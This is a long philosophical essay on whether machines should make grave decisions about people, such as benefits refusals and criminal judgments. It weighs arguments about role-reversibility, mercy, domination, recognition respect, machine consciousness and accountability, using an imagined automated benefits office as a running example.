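Finally, they concede that existing courts often fail the test. A defendant who cannot pay a fine may face a judge who has never worried about money. Replacing that judge with a machine would take away less reversibility than replacing a jury of the defendant's neighbours. A critic therefore has to examine the person who currently decides, rather than assume that every human decider resembles a juror.

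Pasquale applies the argument to benefits as well as prison. He thinks people deserve to plead their case to someone who can understand, and feel in the gut, what losing benefits is like. He also criticises the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability payments. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of error, the likely value of further safeguards and the cost to the government, and ruled against him. Pasquale objects that courts using this test have often ignored how shortened procedures affect claimants' dignity. A more accurate machine would do well on the test, so anyone who thinks the director's plan wrongs claimants needs a further reason of the kind Pasquale gives.

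### Machine judges for machine defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept machine judges and jurors once the legal system also has machine defendants. They offer this to "the sci-fi enthusiasts among us", but it follows from their view. They never claim that being made of silicon makes a judge unfit, and if machines could commit crimes, stand trial and receive sentences, a machine judge could itself be put on trial.

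It is hard to decide what would count as a machine defendant. A legislature could allow prosecutors to charge software, but companies can already be charged with crimes, and nobody infers that a company could sit on a jury. Pasquale takes the principle to require a judge who could experience punishment as a human being would. He cites a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that firms could shield themselves with legally responsible robots, which would take the blame but could not really be punished. On his reading, a change in legal status would not qualify a machine to judge, and the question becomes whether machines can suffer.

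Even a machine that could be punished might not be in a human defendant's place. If courts punished software by deleting or retraining it, a machine judge would be open to punishment, but not to the 10 years in a cell that it could impose on a person. The same problem arises at the benefits office, where the machine would have to be a possible claimant. A law allowing software to apply for a sickness allowance would formally meet that condition, but it would give no claimant a reason to feel better about a refusal.

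### Whether the same ends can be reached another way

Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that reversibility matters when people judge people. He calls it a formal ideal of democratic governance, meaning that it concerns the arrangement of roles, and argues that it serves substantive ends. The arrangement is necessary with human judges but may not be with machine judges, because other means might secure the same ends. He concludes more generally that formal and substantive ideals that usually go together can stop doing so when a new technology changes the facts, so each needs its own examination.

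The reply depends on having a complete list of the ends that the requirement serves. A shop may require two cashiers to count the till together so that neither can steal. If a machine that cannot steal takes over the counting, it doesn't need a partner, and an owner who insists on one is keeping a rule that no longer serves its purpose. But if the second cashier was also there to learn the work, sending her away ends her training.

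Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own article gives several ends against which to test it. They want deciders to take the process seriously and to respect the gravity of the decision as the affected person sees it. A tired caseworker may skim the last claim on a Friday afternoon, whereas the system processes every claim the same way. The office could also set the system to require stronger grounds for refusing a claim than for granting one, since a wrongful refusal harms a sick person more than a wrongful payment harms the office. This would protect claimants much as a careful caseworker does, though the officials would be the ones taking the decision seriously, not the system.

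They also want the legal system to recognise the harm that judgment can do to people. The office could publish what it learns from interviewing refused claimants and require the officials who approved the system to respond. Claimants might prefer this to the silent sympathy of a caseworker they never meet.

Self-rule is harder to replace. If elected representatives approved the system and kept the power to withdraw it, citizens could still call it theirs, but they would no longer take part in judging. Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America* (1835), described the jury as a free public school in which citizens learn their rights and take responsibility for their society. Even if a machine tried every case perfectly, citizens would lose that education. Replacing juries would therefore take much more from citizens than replacing caseworkers at the benefits office. The loss there would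 be small, because the caseworkers are employees and claimants have never decided each other's claims.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that reversibility has value in itself, so something would be missing even if another arrangement secured all these ends. Imagine two countries with the same verdicts, the same care for defendants and the same popular control of the courts, differing only in that one has human judges and the other has machines. If a defendant in the second country has a complaint, Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply fails. Some people will feel sure that the defendant has one. But it is hard to say what it is without appealing to one of the ends that the example holds equal, and a complaint so hard to state seems too weak to outweigh a large number of wrongful refusals.

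Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not recommend machine judges. In a separate article, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, he argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would reach them through correlations, such as patterns in the wording of legal texts. He thinks this cannot supply the kind of rationale that a valid judicial decision needs. If so, the machine's fault lies in how it reaches decisions, and giving it something to lose would not help.

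### Whether only someone who could need mercy can show it

In 2023 Henderson and Brennan-Marquez gave another reason to value reversibility, drawing on the philosophy of criminal justice from Anaximander to Aristotle and Seneca. They argue that reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. If they are right, reversibility is a means to mercy, which machine judges could not provide.

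Mercy here means treating someone less harshly than justice allows. The argument that it cannot be automated is that a rule granting leniency turns it into something defendants are owed. If a court programs its machine to halve the sentence of every defendant who is caring for a dying parent, any such defendant can demand the reduction as a matter of justice. Adding more exceptions would have the same result. The court could instead have the machine release one prisoner in a hundred at random, but nobody would be showing mercy to a prisoner freed by chance.

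This shows that following a rule is not enough for mercy, but the point applies to people as well. A merciful human judge usually has reasons, such as remorse, youth or a sick child. If she does, fairness is a reason for her to treat similar defendants alike, and a machine could learn the pattern from her past sentences. It could then release the same prisoners on the same days. But perhaps it could not copy the attitude of someone who has the power to punish and holds back out of concern. Whether that attitude matters apart from the shorter sentence depends on whether somebody must feel how serious a decision is.

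The link between mercy and reversibility is also weaker than it looks. Seneca wrote his treatise on mercy for the young emperor Nero, who was as unlikely as anyone in Rome to become a defendant. Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023) explains that the opening arguments appeal to Nero's self-interest, since a merciful emperor will be loved and obeyed rather than hated and plotted against. Seneca then defines mercy partly as leniency by a superior towards an inferior. His main example is Augustus, who pardoned a man named Cinna for plotting to kill him. If that pardon was merciful, a decider can show mercy without any prospect of trading places with the person spared.

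Henderson and Brennan-Marquez claim only that reversibility "facilitates" mercy, so one merciful emperor doesn't refute them. Seneca also gives them some support when he tells Nero that everyone has done wrong and that few judges are innocent under the law they enforce. Rousseau has the same thought about himself in *The Social Contract*. He argues that frequent pardons are a sign of a state in decline, then breaks off because his heart protests, and leaves the subject to a just man who has never needed pardon. But Seneca also suspects that the people slowest to forgive are those who have often had reason to ask for forgiveness. People who were once poor or in trouble sometimes judge others in the same position harshly because they themselves got out of it.

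There is some evidence that jurors are more lenient than professional judges. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that juries had heard. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the cases, the jury was more lenient in 19%, and the judge was more lenient in 3%. One would expect this if reversibility encouraged mercy, but jurors may also have demanded stronger proof. Acquitting someone because of doubt is not mercy, since a defendant whose guilt remains in doubt is entitled to go free. The judges also sometimes knew facts that the jury did not, such as a defendant's criminal record.

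Brennan-Marquez has since given a lecture that seems more cautious, judging by the summary in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the summary, the merciful part of judgment is "far harder to automate", and the lecture considered how people and machines should share responsibility in law. The law already separates mercy from sentencing to some extent. Perry, in *Mercy*, observes that it counts a pardon as an act of mercy, but not a lenient sentence. A country could therefore have machines pass sentence and people grant pardons. This would preserve mercy for prisoners whose cases reached those people, but would probably do little for anyone who did not know how to ask for a pardon.

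The mercy argument has little bearing on the director's plan. The statute entitles sick people to the allowance, so a caseworker who grants a valid claim gives the claimant what she is owed, and one who grants an invalid claim breaks the law. If a claimant missed a deadline because her hospital lost the records, a good official owes her what Aristotle called equity, the correction of a general rule when it goes wrong in a case its makers did not foresee. The system may fail to make that correction, which is a strong reason for human review, but the correction is not mercy. Mercy would be relevant if the office could forgive a debt, for example when a claimant has spent money that she knew was paid to her by mistake.

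### Whether a machine puts one person above another

A caseworker who is free to forgive a debt is also free to refuse, and claimants may feel they have to please her. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) want to reduce this kind of discretion, arguing from the same ideals of freedom and equality that lead others to distrust machines.

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it is an agent that can interfere with the other's choices intentionally and without being subject to control. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree even if the master never interferes with her, because he could do so whenever he liked. Pettit's informal test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

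Laws limit domination by controlling officials, but somebody has to interpret the laws. Pettit accepts official discretion when people can contest decisions, trust the official with good reason, have equal influence over the law, and can accept the reasons behind it. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. Their example is police officers who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens adopted that standard together and could challenge each search, the standard is so vague that a person's freedom in the street would still depend on an officer's will.

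An automated system has no will, so on Pettit's definition it cannot dominate anybody. Claimants don't have to wonder whether it is in a bad mood or whether they were polite enough. Sparks and Jayaram add that automation reduces the power of officials without creating a new social hierarchy. People who think of equality as the absence of social ranks should therefore welcome it. When the system refuses a claim, no person has used discretion over the claimant, and the machine has no social rank above hers.

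The strongest challenge to the idea that equality requires judge and judged to be able to swap roles is that automation leaves no person in the position of power. Aristotle reported that democrats understood freedom partly as ruling and being ruled in turn. Juries work in roughly this way, since people serve for a time and none of them keeps the power. But if the wrong in being judged lies in having a superior, automation avoids it at least as well as having citizens take turns.

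Critics can respond that the position isn't empty, because somebody designed the machine and somebody else chose to use it. Sparks and Jayaram discuss this objection and think that even a biased system has one advantage over a biased official, because its makers fix the criteria in advance and cannot adjust them for someone they dislike. But they agree that this isn't enough, and that a bank's lending algorithm may simply carry out the will of the bankers. For automation to reduce domination, the people's representatives or their delegates must introduce it, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must give weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

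The director's plan meets these conditions only in part. Claimants can contest a refusal, but it is unclear whether the statute lets the director hand decisions to a machine. The system also learned from old files and may give weight to things that nobody chose or would defend, such as a doctor's writing style. Sparks and Jayaram's case is most convincing for simple rules. A driver ticketed by a red-light camera knows exactly what she did, but a claimant the system refuses may have no idea what would have changed the decision. If so, she can't plan around the rule, as Sparks and Jayaram claim people can.

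Inequality can also exist without a dominating individual. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men and women alike, but she argues that only the women are dominated, because the authorities would punish him for attacking a man. Something similar could happen if the government assigned sick people's claims to software while wealthy taxpayers kept human officers who would listen to them. No individual would dominate the claimants, but they could reasonably conclude that the state thought less of them.

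Sparks and Jayaram end with a doubt about their own approach. Theories like theirs are mainly about removing bad relationships and include little about the value of good ones, which may explain why people remain uneasy about a machine that could send them to jail. Role-reversibility can be read as describing one such good relationship. If so, the disagreement is about whether citizens are owed a relationship with those who decide their cases or only protection from being ranked below them. Protection seems to matter more for a routine claim, but the case for a relationship is much stronger in a criminal trial, where the community condemns one of its members.

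### Counting what would have to differ

Anyone who still thinks reversibility matters can test a decider by asking how many things would have to be different for the decider to be in the affected person's place. They can then ask the same about the affected person taking the decider's place, to distinguish full reversibility from exposure to the rule.

| Decider | To be in the affected person's place, the decider would need | To be the decider, the affected person would need |
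|---|---|---|
| A juror trying a fellow citizen | An accusation | A different draw of names |
| A caseworker deciding a claim | An illness or injury | Better health and a job at the office |
| A judge deciding where a child will live | To be a child again | To grow up, study law and win an appointment |
| An official deciding a refugee's claim to asylum | To have been born elsewhere and to have fled | Citizenship and a job in the service |
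| A foreign engineer choosing the evidence setting | To move to the country and fall ill | Technical training and a job at the firm |
| The benefits system | A body, a need for income and a right to claim | To stop being a person |

The number of differences alone can mislead, because it depends on how finely one divides the facts. "Falling ill" could count as one change, or as three if one lists hurting a back, losing a job and running out of savings separately. The number also doesn't measure likelihood. Three coin tosses that must all come up heads count as three differences, yet that result is far more likely, at one in eight, than a single event with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The odds matter to the incentive reason, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is about what separates the two people, however unlikely the change may be.

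It is therefore more useful to ask what kind of difference separates a decider from the person being judged. Some differences come from events that could still happen to the decider, such as an illness or an accusation. Others are fixed facts about a person's life, such as age or country of birth. The automated benefits system differs from a claimant in a more basic way, since nothing that could happen to it would make it a sick person who needs money.

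The objector has to choose between two meanings of "could have been in her place". If it means that the decider could still end up there, the caseworker passes easily, but the asylum official and the judge in the child's case fail along with the machine. If it means that the decider could have been there after a different birth or a different life, every human being passes and only the machine fails. The second meaning avoids condemning family courts and asylum offices, but the number of differences no longer matters, and the requirement amounts to saying that the decider must be human.

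At the benefits office, both readings count against the director's plan, because it replaces someone who could fall ill and need to make a claim. Only the claimants who never challenge a refusal would lose out, since those who do will get a caseworker. At an asylum office, replacing the official with a machine would lose nothing on the first reading, because the official could not have become a refugee from the applicant's country. On the second reading, it would lose as much as it does at the benefits office. An objector who thinks so has to explain why it matters to applicants that the decider is of their own species, when the decider will never live their life.

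## Whether someone must feel the weight of the decision, and whether a machine could

Susienka thinks people who face a life-changing decision have a claim to a decider who understands what it will do to their lives. An asylum official can understand this about an applicant even though he will never be a refugee, but in her view software cannot understand it about anyone. Her explanation doesn't depend on the decider's species or on whether the decider could trade places with the person affected.

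### What people may claim besides the right answer

Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. People earn some kinds of respect by doing things well, but every moral agent has a claim to recognition respect, including a defendant whose conduct the judge rightly despises. Her argument has four steps:

1. When a decision goes to the core of someone's life, recognition respect requires somebody to bear its moral weight.
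2. To bear that weight is to adopt the decision as one's own judgment about this particular person, aware of what it will mean for them.
3. Doing so takes self-consciousness, emotion and a vulnerability shared with the person judged, which makes compassion possible.
4. Machines have none of these, so a machine's decision denies the person recognition even when it is correct.

Suppose the benefits office correctly refuses two claims. For the first, a caseworker notices that the claimant has children and is behind on the rent, reads the medical report again, and signs the refusal. The system handles the second. Susienka thinks the office has treated only the first claimant as a moral equal. Having a clerk sign the system's letter wouldn't help, since someone who passes on a result has not adopted it as her own judgment. Nor would putting every claimant through the same system, because Susienka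 thinks people can receive identical treatment without anyone recognising them.

The shared vulnerability in the third step is a looser requirement than exposure to the rule. A caseworker meets it if she has a body that can fail and things she would hate to lose, even if she is not at risk of the claimant's illness. Judges in children's cases and asylum officials therefore meet it too. But the looser requirement makes it less clear why the decider needs to be vulnerable rather than imaginative. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that a machine judge might consider more evidence than a human one but could not put itself in the position of the person it was judging. On this view, vulnerability matters because people need some experience of loss to imagine someone else's.

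Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, reach a similar conclusion with less emphasis on emotion. They imagine computer models that predict with perfect accuracy how each juror would vote, using the same rules of inference and decision as the juror. A court selects its jurors in the usual way, sends them home and uses the models' predicted votes instead. The verdicts are the same as the jurors would have given, and the court could even publish everything about how the models produced them. Grant and colleagues still find the policy objectionable, because no member of the community has thought about the defendant's claims and taken responsibility for the punishment. The policy lacks what they call "agential consideration", in which a full moral agent reasons in good faith about how to treat the person.

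Readers may doubt their unease at this example, because it is hard to believe in a model that never errs and because defendants in some countries have a legal right to a jury of fellow citizens. Grant and colleagues accept that the legal right explains part of the unease, but not all of it.

Their duty is also easier to defend than Susienka's. She writes that deciding someone's fate "ought not leave us cold", whereas a juror who weighed the evidence carefully and calmly would satisfy Grant and colleagues. It is hard to see how such a juror wrongs the defendant. A caseworker who grieved over every refusal might also become worse at her job, or leave it. The claimant can reasonably demand that the decider grasp how serious the decision is and let that affect how carefully she works. The case against machines depends on whether anyone could grasp this without ever having felt anything.

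Susienka cites a 2015 paper by Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser about weapons that choose their own targets. They argued that moral judgment needs at least one of several abilities that machines lack in principle, including moral imagination, perceiving a fact as a moral consideration, and having moral experiences with a particular felt character. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, their position is that such weapons would be impermissible even if they made moral decisions as well as people do, because they cannot act for the right reasons.

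Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that nobody can reduce morality to a list of instructions for a computer to follow. Grant and colleagues reply that systems trained on examples don't need such a list, and can pick up patterns too subtle for anyone to write down. This reply weakens the case that a machine must decide badly, but not the argument about reasons, because a machine could learn the pattern of good decisions without caring about anything that makes them good.

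Purves and Jenkins, two of the three, have since acknowledged with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a machine is significantly worse for a soldier than being killed by another soldier. A refused claimant could similarly ask why a refusal letter from a machine is significantly worse for her than one from a person.

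### What the deciders lose

Susienka thinks people who hand over grave decisions also diminish themselves. She draws on John Dewey, who argued in 1937 that democracy needs every adult to take part in forming the values by which people live together. Those who feel shut out lose what he called effective responsibility, the sense that the state of their society is partly up to them. Susienka expects the same to happen to people who leave hard decisions to machines.

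Her best example concerns law. Norman Spaulding, a legal scholar, holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. People who apply a law to a particular person face that question repeatedly and sometimes answer no, as when jurors acquit a defendant because they think the law is unjust. At the benefits office, the system would apply the statute's definition of illness 20,000 times without anyone being troubled by it. A caseworker who has refused 20 people with the same fluctuating illness may start to suspect that the definition is bad, and tell the director.

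Tamez and Symons treat dignity differently in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), published in the same journal. They hold that the basic worth of a human being cannot rise or fall, so no technology can reduce it. But people can lose social dignity, the standing they have through the roles they fill. A judge has this standing partly because she gives reasons for her rulings, and she may lose some of it if she relies on a system nobody can explain or stops exercising her own judgment. On this account, caseworkers who no longer decide claims would lose skill and status but none of their basic worth.

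That description of the harm is more cautious, and an office could check it. The director could find out whether her staff still notice faults in the statute after a year with the system. Caseworkers might notice more faults if they use the time it saves them to work on contested claims. Susienka's prediction about democracy is harder to test, and she offers little evidence for it, though it is more plausible for a society that automates its courts, hospitals and welfare offices together than for one office.

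### Whether there is a moral right to a human decision

Susienka concludes from these two harms that people have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases. She leaves it to public debate to decide which ones, but expects them to include cases about liberty, health and close relationships. A sickness allowance is probably a borderline case. Refusals also seem more troubling than grants, even though a grant can change a life just as much. Someone who gets the money she needs on the day she applies is unlikely to feel that the office has degraded her.

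Tasioulas (2022) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* why the right might cover some grave decisions but not others. A patient who may have cancer wants the most accurate diagnosis and has little reason to mind whether a person or a machine makes it. But Tasioulas thinks that using a robot judge for criminal sentencing would sacrifice reciprocity among fellow citizens, even if its sentences were less biased, because the robot does not share in human solidarity and cannot answer for its decisions as a human judge can.

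The contrast suggests that the right depends on the kind of decision as well as the stakes. A diagnosis reports a fact about the patient, while a criminal sentence expresses the community's condemnation and deliberately imposes a harm. Refusing an allowance falls somewhere between them, because it combines a finding about the claimant's condition, which resembles a diagnosis, with a judgment about how much doubt she should have to dispel before others support her. Susienka disagrees with Tasioulas about medicine, since she counts doctors among those who must feel the weight of their decisions. But the two may be thinking of different stages of care, because a patient can want a machine to read the scan and a doctor to decide with her what to do next.

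Tasioulas has another argument, for cases in which there is no single best answer. Someone choosing between teaching and surgery may find that neither career is better overall, so the choice partly expresses their character. If bail or sentencing decisions are sometimes like this, some of the variation among judges is acceptable rather than an error that software should remove. He admits that consistency is a reason against allowing such variation. If two claimants have the same illness and only one gets the allowance, the other has a strong complaint, so this argument is weak for benefits decisions.

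Aziz Huq argues against the right to a human decision, although Susienka lists him among its advocates. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for it: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and offering reasons, the complaint that machines neither reason nor treat people as individuals, and harmful effects on society. He finds that none justifies a general right. He would usually prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one that people can enforce in court and that takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

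One of these grounds is central to Susienka's case. She objects that a statistical system describes people who resemble her in certain respects, when she deserves a judgment about herself. But a caseworker who reads that a claimant has a slipped disc also relies on what she knows about other people with slipped discs. The director's system would read the claimant's own medical evidence, as the caseworker does. Any difference in how well they attend to individuals comes from how much of the file each takes into account, and better software could narrow it.

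Huq also says that machines should not make decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments. This brings him closer to Susienka than his conclusion suggests. But he counts welfare decisions among those machines could feasibly make, while she would want to know how much a refusal hurts. Both would have reason to keep people in charge of the evidence setting, because deciding who bears the burden of doubt is a moral choice. They would disagree about whether a person must also look at each file.

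### Officials who feel nothing either

A bored caseworker may feel nothing about a claim, and another may dislike people who claim benefits and enjoy refusing them. If a claimant is wronged whenever nobody feels the weight of deciding her case, human officials commit that wrong every day. The argument then seems to count against the existing office too, and it gives no reason to prefer that office to the machine.

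Susienka's defenders can answer that the bored caseworker has a duty to take the claimant seriously and breaches it. The claimant can complain that the caseworker should have read the file properly. The caseworker may feel ashamed and apologise, or her supervisor may discipline her or reduce her workload. These responses make sense because she could have done better. The system cannot breach a duty to take the claimant seriously because it cannot have one. If it decides alone, the claimant has a claim to recognition that nobody in the office can meet.

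Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use a similar distinction. They imagine a soldier who is a sociopath and does not respond to moral reasons, even though he might shoot only legitimate targets. Armies cannot identify every such recruit, but expecting a few to get past screening is different from deciding to fight wars with them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare using autonomous weapons to deciding to fight wars with such soldiers.

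The distinction also shows that whoever gave the system the decision commits the wrong, because the system cannot. Grant and colleagues make this point about weapons. An army that lets software choose its targets has handed the decision to kill to something that cannot give the victims any consideration, whereas nobody has handed over that decision when a bomb malfunctions and hits civilians. Similarly, the director would wrong the claimants by arranging the office so that nobody has to think about them.

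This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that an unfilled duty is worse than a broken one. For a claimant facing a hostile official, an unfilled duty is probably better. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) defends a parallel claim about war, that weapons incapable of acting for wrong reasons are morally preferable to ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable to such weapons. A claimant whom officials have insulted for years may likewise prefer software to officials.

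In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise arguments that machines should make decisions because humans make them badly. They think such arguments overlook the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. This is a fair warning against assuming that a machine must be better than the flawed official it replaces, but how much people lose when a machine takes over still depends partly on how flawed the official was.

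Suppose the office refuses 1,000 claims a month and its caseworkers give serious thought to 300 of them. Automating these decisions would take recognition away from 300 people and only the prospect of it from the other 700. If the system also prevented 50 wrongful refusals, the director would have to weigh 50 people's rent against 300 people's claim to serious attention. The two have no common unit, but the comparison would look very different if the caseworkers thought seriously about 950 claims, or about 10. She should also consider hiring more staff, which might increase the number of claims given serious thought and reduce errors.

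Susienka accepts that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall, for instance where the alternative is a long delay, and she would not stop people who have faced biased treatment from choosing an AI judge. She asks those who make this trade-off to admit what they are giving up, and she worries that each such decision reduces the incentive to train people for the work. Grant and colleagues also hold that other benefits can outweigh the duty they propose. Neither view supports the claim that a machine's binding decisions are always illegitimate.

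### What people think of machine judges

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies. Participants read about moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, and in all four fields they preferred that a person make them rather than a machine. Their aversion to machines making these decisions was statistically linked to the belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel, and it persisted when the machine's decision turned out well.

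Bigman and Gray then tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to advice, or by making it seem more capable of experience or more expert. Some of these changes helped, but none reliably removed the aversion. The results fit Susienka's theory well, but the studies used short descriptions of imaginary machines and took place several years before most people had used a chatbot.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which people read about legal proceedings and rated how fair they were. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI system, whether the parties got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Other things equal, people rated human judges as fairer. Hearings and interpretable decisions improved the AI judge's ratings, and in some comparisons an AI judge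 that offered both seemed no less fair than a human judge who offered neither.

The gap was related more to beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judges were than to distinctively human qualities. This poses a problem for Susienka. If people distrust machine judges mainly because they expect more mistakes, a good enough record should win them over. But the two projects asked different questions. Someone can think it wrong to let a machine make a moral decision and also think a particular machine ran a fair hearing.

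Research from 2025 found mixed attitudes to moral advice from machines. Danica Dillion, Gray and colleagues found that Americans rated ethical advice from the language model GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in a *New York Times* ethics column. But Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Even people who agreed with an artificial adviser's recommendation expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. Both studies concern advice, which people are free to ignore, so they provide little evidence about who may issue a refusal.

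Attitudes outside the laboratory are mixed too. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and went back to relying on human judgment, which found far fewer. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and takes this as a sign of how little people trust one another. *A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review's commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may eventually give way to demands for artificial ones.

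People's opinions cannot settle whether a decider has the moral right to decide, but they matter more to Susienka's argument than to most, because part of her complaint is about the attitude a decision communicates. Whether a decision is insulting depends partly on what people take it to mean. If everyone came to see a machine's refusal as no more insulting than a rejected bank card, that part of the complaint would weaken. The rest would remain, since someone can fail to receive serious consideration without noticing or minding.

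### A penalty, a represented loss and a felt one

Engineers already speak of penalising a system for its mistakes, which sounds like giving it something to lose. Suppose they set a penalty of R for refusing someone who qualifies and P for paying someone who does not. Let q be the system's estimate of the chance that a claimant qualifies. It does better to refuse when the expected penalty for refusing is lower than the expected penalty for paying:

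qR < (1 − q)P, or q < P/(P + R)

If the penalties are equal, the system refuses anyone whose chance of qualifying is below 1/2. If the penalty for a wrongful refusal is five times as large as the other, it refuses only people whose chance is below 1/6.

But the penalty is a number in a calculation. During training, a program adjusts the system's internal settings to reduce the total penalty. Training usually ends before the office starts using the system, so the system may receive no penalty when it later refuses a real claimant by mistake. Even if it does receive one, the calculation does not require the system to mind.

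Some machines also represent their own possible losses and plan around them. A delivery robot may track its battery charge, predict that a steep route will drain it, and choose another. Language models can do something similar with words. In a 2024 study by Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, models played a game for points in which the highest-scoring option came with a stated penalty of pain. Several models gave up points once the described pain was intense enough. They acted on information about a loss, but nobody hurt them, and they had learned from a great deal of human writing about avoiding pain.

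Felt suffering differs from other kinds of loss because it is bad for the one who has it. A migraine signals a person to lie down, but it also hurts. Only felt suffering would give a machine the kind of stake that Susienka's argument requires, and it is the kind of loss that researchers find hardest to detect.

### What the evidence on machine consciousness leaves open

To assess whether a machine could be conscious, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues list features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as sharing information widely across a system or monitoring its own states, and check which of them the machine has. In 2023 they found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. They developed the method further in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). Its results can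 only be as reliable as the theories, and most of its indicators rest on the assumption that the right computation would be enough for consciousness.

Both points are in dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test of two leading theories of consciousness with 256 participants. Supporters of each theory had agreed beforehand what it predicted, and the results contradicted important predictions of both. That year the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive. If he is right, a computer program could have every feature on the list and still feel nothing.

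Asking a language model whether it feels the weight of a decision is of limited use, because it has read many human descriptions of feelings and can produce more of them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested self-reports that he could check. He inserted patterns of activity representing a particular idea into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Because he knew which idea he had inserted, he could tell whether the answer was right. The model Claude Opus 4.1 identified the idea about 20% of the time. This suggests a narrow and unreliable ability to report on its own internal states, which is different from feeling anything, and Lindsey did not claim otherwise.

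Derek Shiller, Laura Duffy and colleagues combined many indicators under rival views of consciousness in *Initial Results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026). They found that the evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much more strongly against it in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Developers have since replaced the language models in these studies, so the findings may not hold for newer ones.

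The premise that machines experience nothing is therefore much safer for some machines than for others. A program that sorts claims using patterns in old files has few of the features that make researchers wonder whether language models have experiences, so the director can reasonably assume that it feels nothing. It would be unreasonable to be as confident about every machine, including those not yet built.

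Even a conscious machine might not suffer, and one that suffered might not understand anyone else's suffering. A bat can presumably feel pain, but it cannot take responsibility for a decision. To meet Susienka's standard, a machine that refuses an allowance would have to understand what losing it means to this claimant and accept the decision as its own. She adds that an artificial agent might still lack the relationships that give judges and doctors their duties. Grant and colleagues similarly suggest that a defendant may be owed consideration from fellow citizens in particular, which even a sentient machine could not give.

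### Whether to build a machine that can suffer

If the problem with machine deciders is that they have nothing to lose, an engineer might propose giving them something to lose. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a similar proposal for military robots. Because these robots will sometimes make mistakes, it treats the ability to interpret human blame and respond properly as an engineering requirement. When the tribunal criticised a refusal, a benefits system could likewise flag similar claims and apply a stricter test to the next one.

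That would be useful, and the system would only need to represent the loss to do it. But a claimant who wanted someone to take her seriously would get no more recognition than before. To give her that recognition, the engineer would have to build a system that actually felt bad.

It isn't clear what should make a machine feel bad. If it suffered whenever it wrongly refused someone, it would have a selfish reason to grant doubtful claims, much as the mayor in *Tumey* had a selfish reason to convict. That reason would be even stronger if it suffered at every refusal, including the correct ones. Good judges decide well because they care about the people in front of them, and their distress over mistakes is at most a side effect of caring. An engineer who gave a machine the distress without the concern would leave out what makes good judges decide well.

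The machine would also have interests of its own. A caseworker chose her job, gets paid and can go home, whereas the system might process thousands of claims a day in many copies, with no way to leave. In Isaac Asimov's story *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), a computer that has to deal with all of humanity's problems plots its own destruction because it wants to die. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because such research might cause suffering on a vast scale.

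Creating a being who can suffer is not always wrong, since parents do it too. But parents normally want a good life for the child, while the office would be creating a sufferer to make its refusals more acceptable to other people, when it already employs caseworkers who can take claimants seriously. It also could not prove to claimants that the machine's distress was real. They would have gained nothing if it was not, and if it was, the office would have made a new victim with its own claim to recognition from the director.

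## Who answers when a machine decides

A refused claimant might gain a lot from making somebody explain the refusal, but she gains nothing from a machine's distress. People who complain that a machine has nothing to lose may really want someone who has to explain its decisions. They expect an official who could get into trouble to take their questions seriously, and they doubt that anyone will answer for a decision no official made.

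### The parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must tell the forum what it did and why. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may then face consequences, from bad publicity to dismissal or prison.

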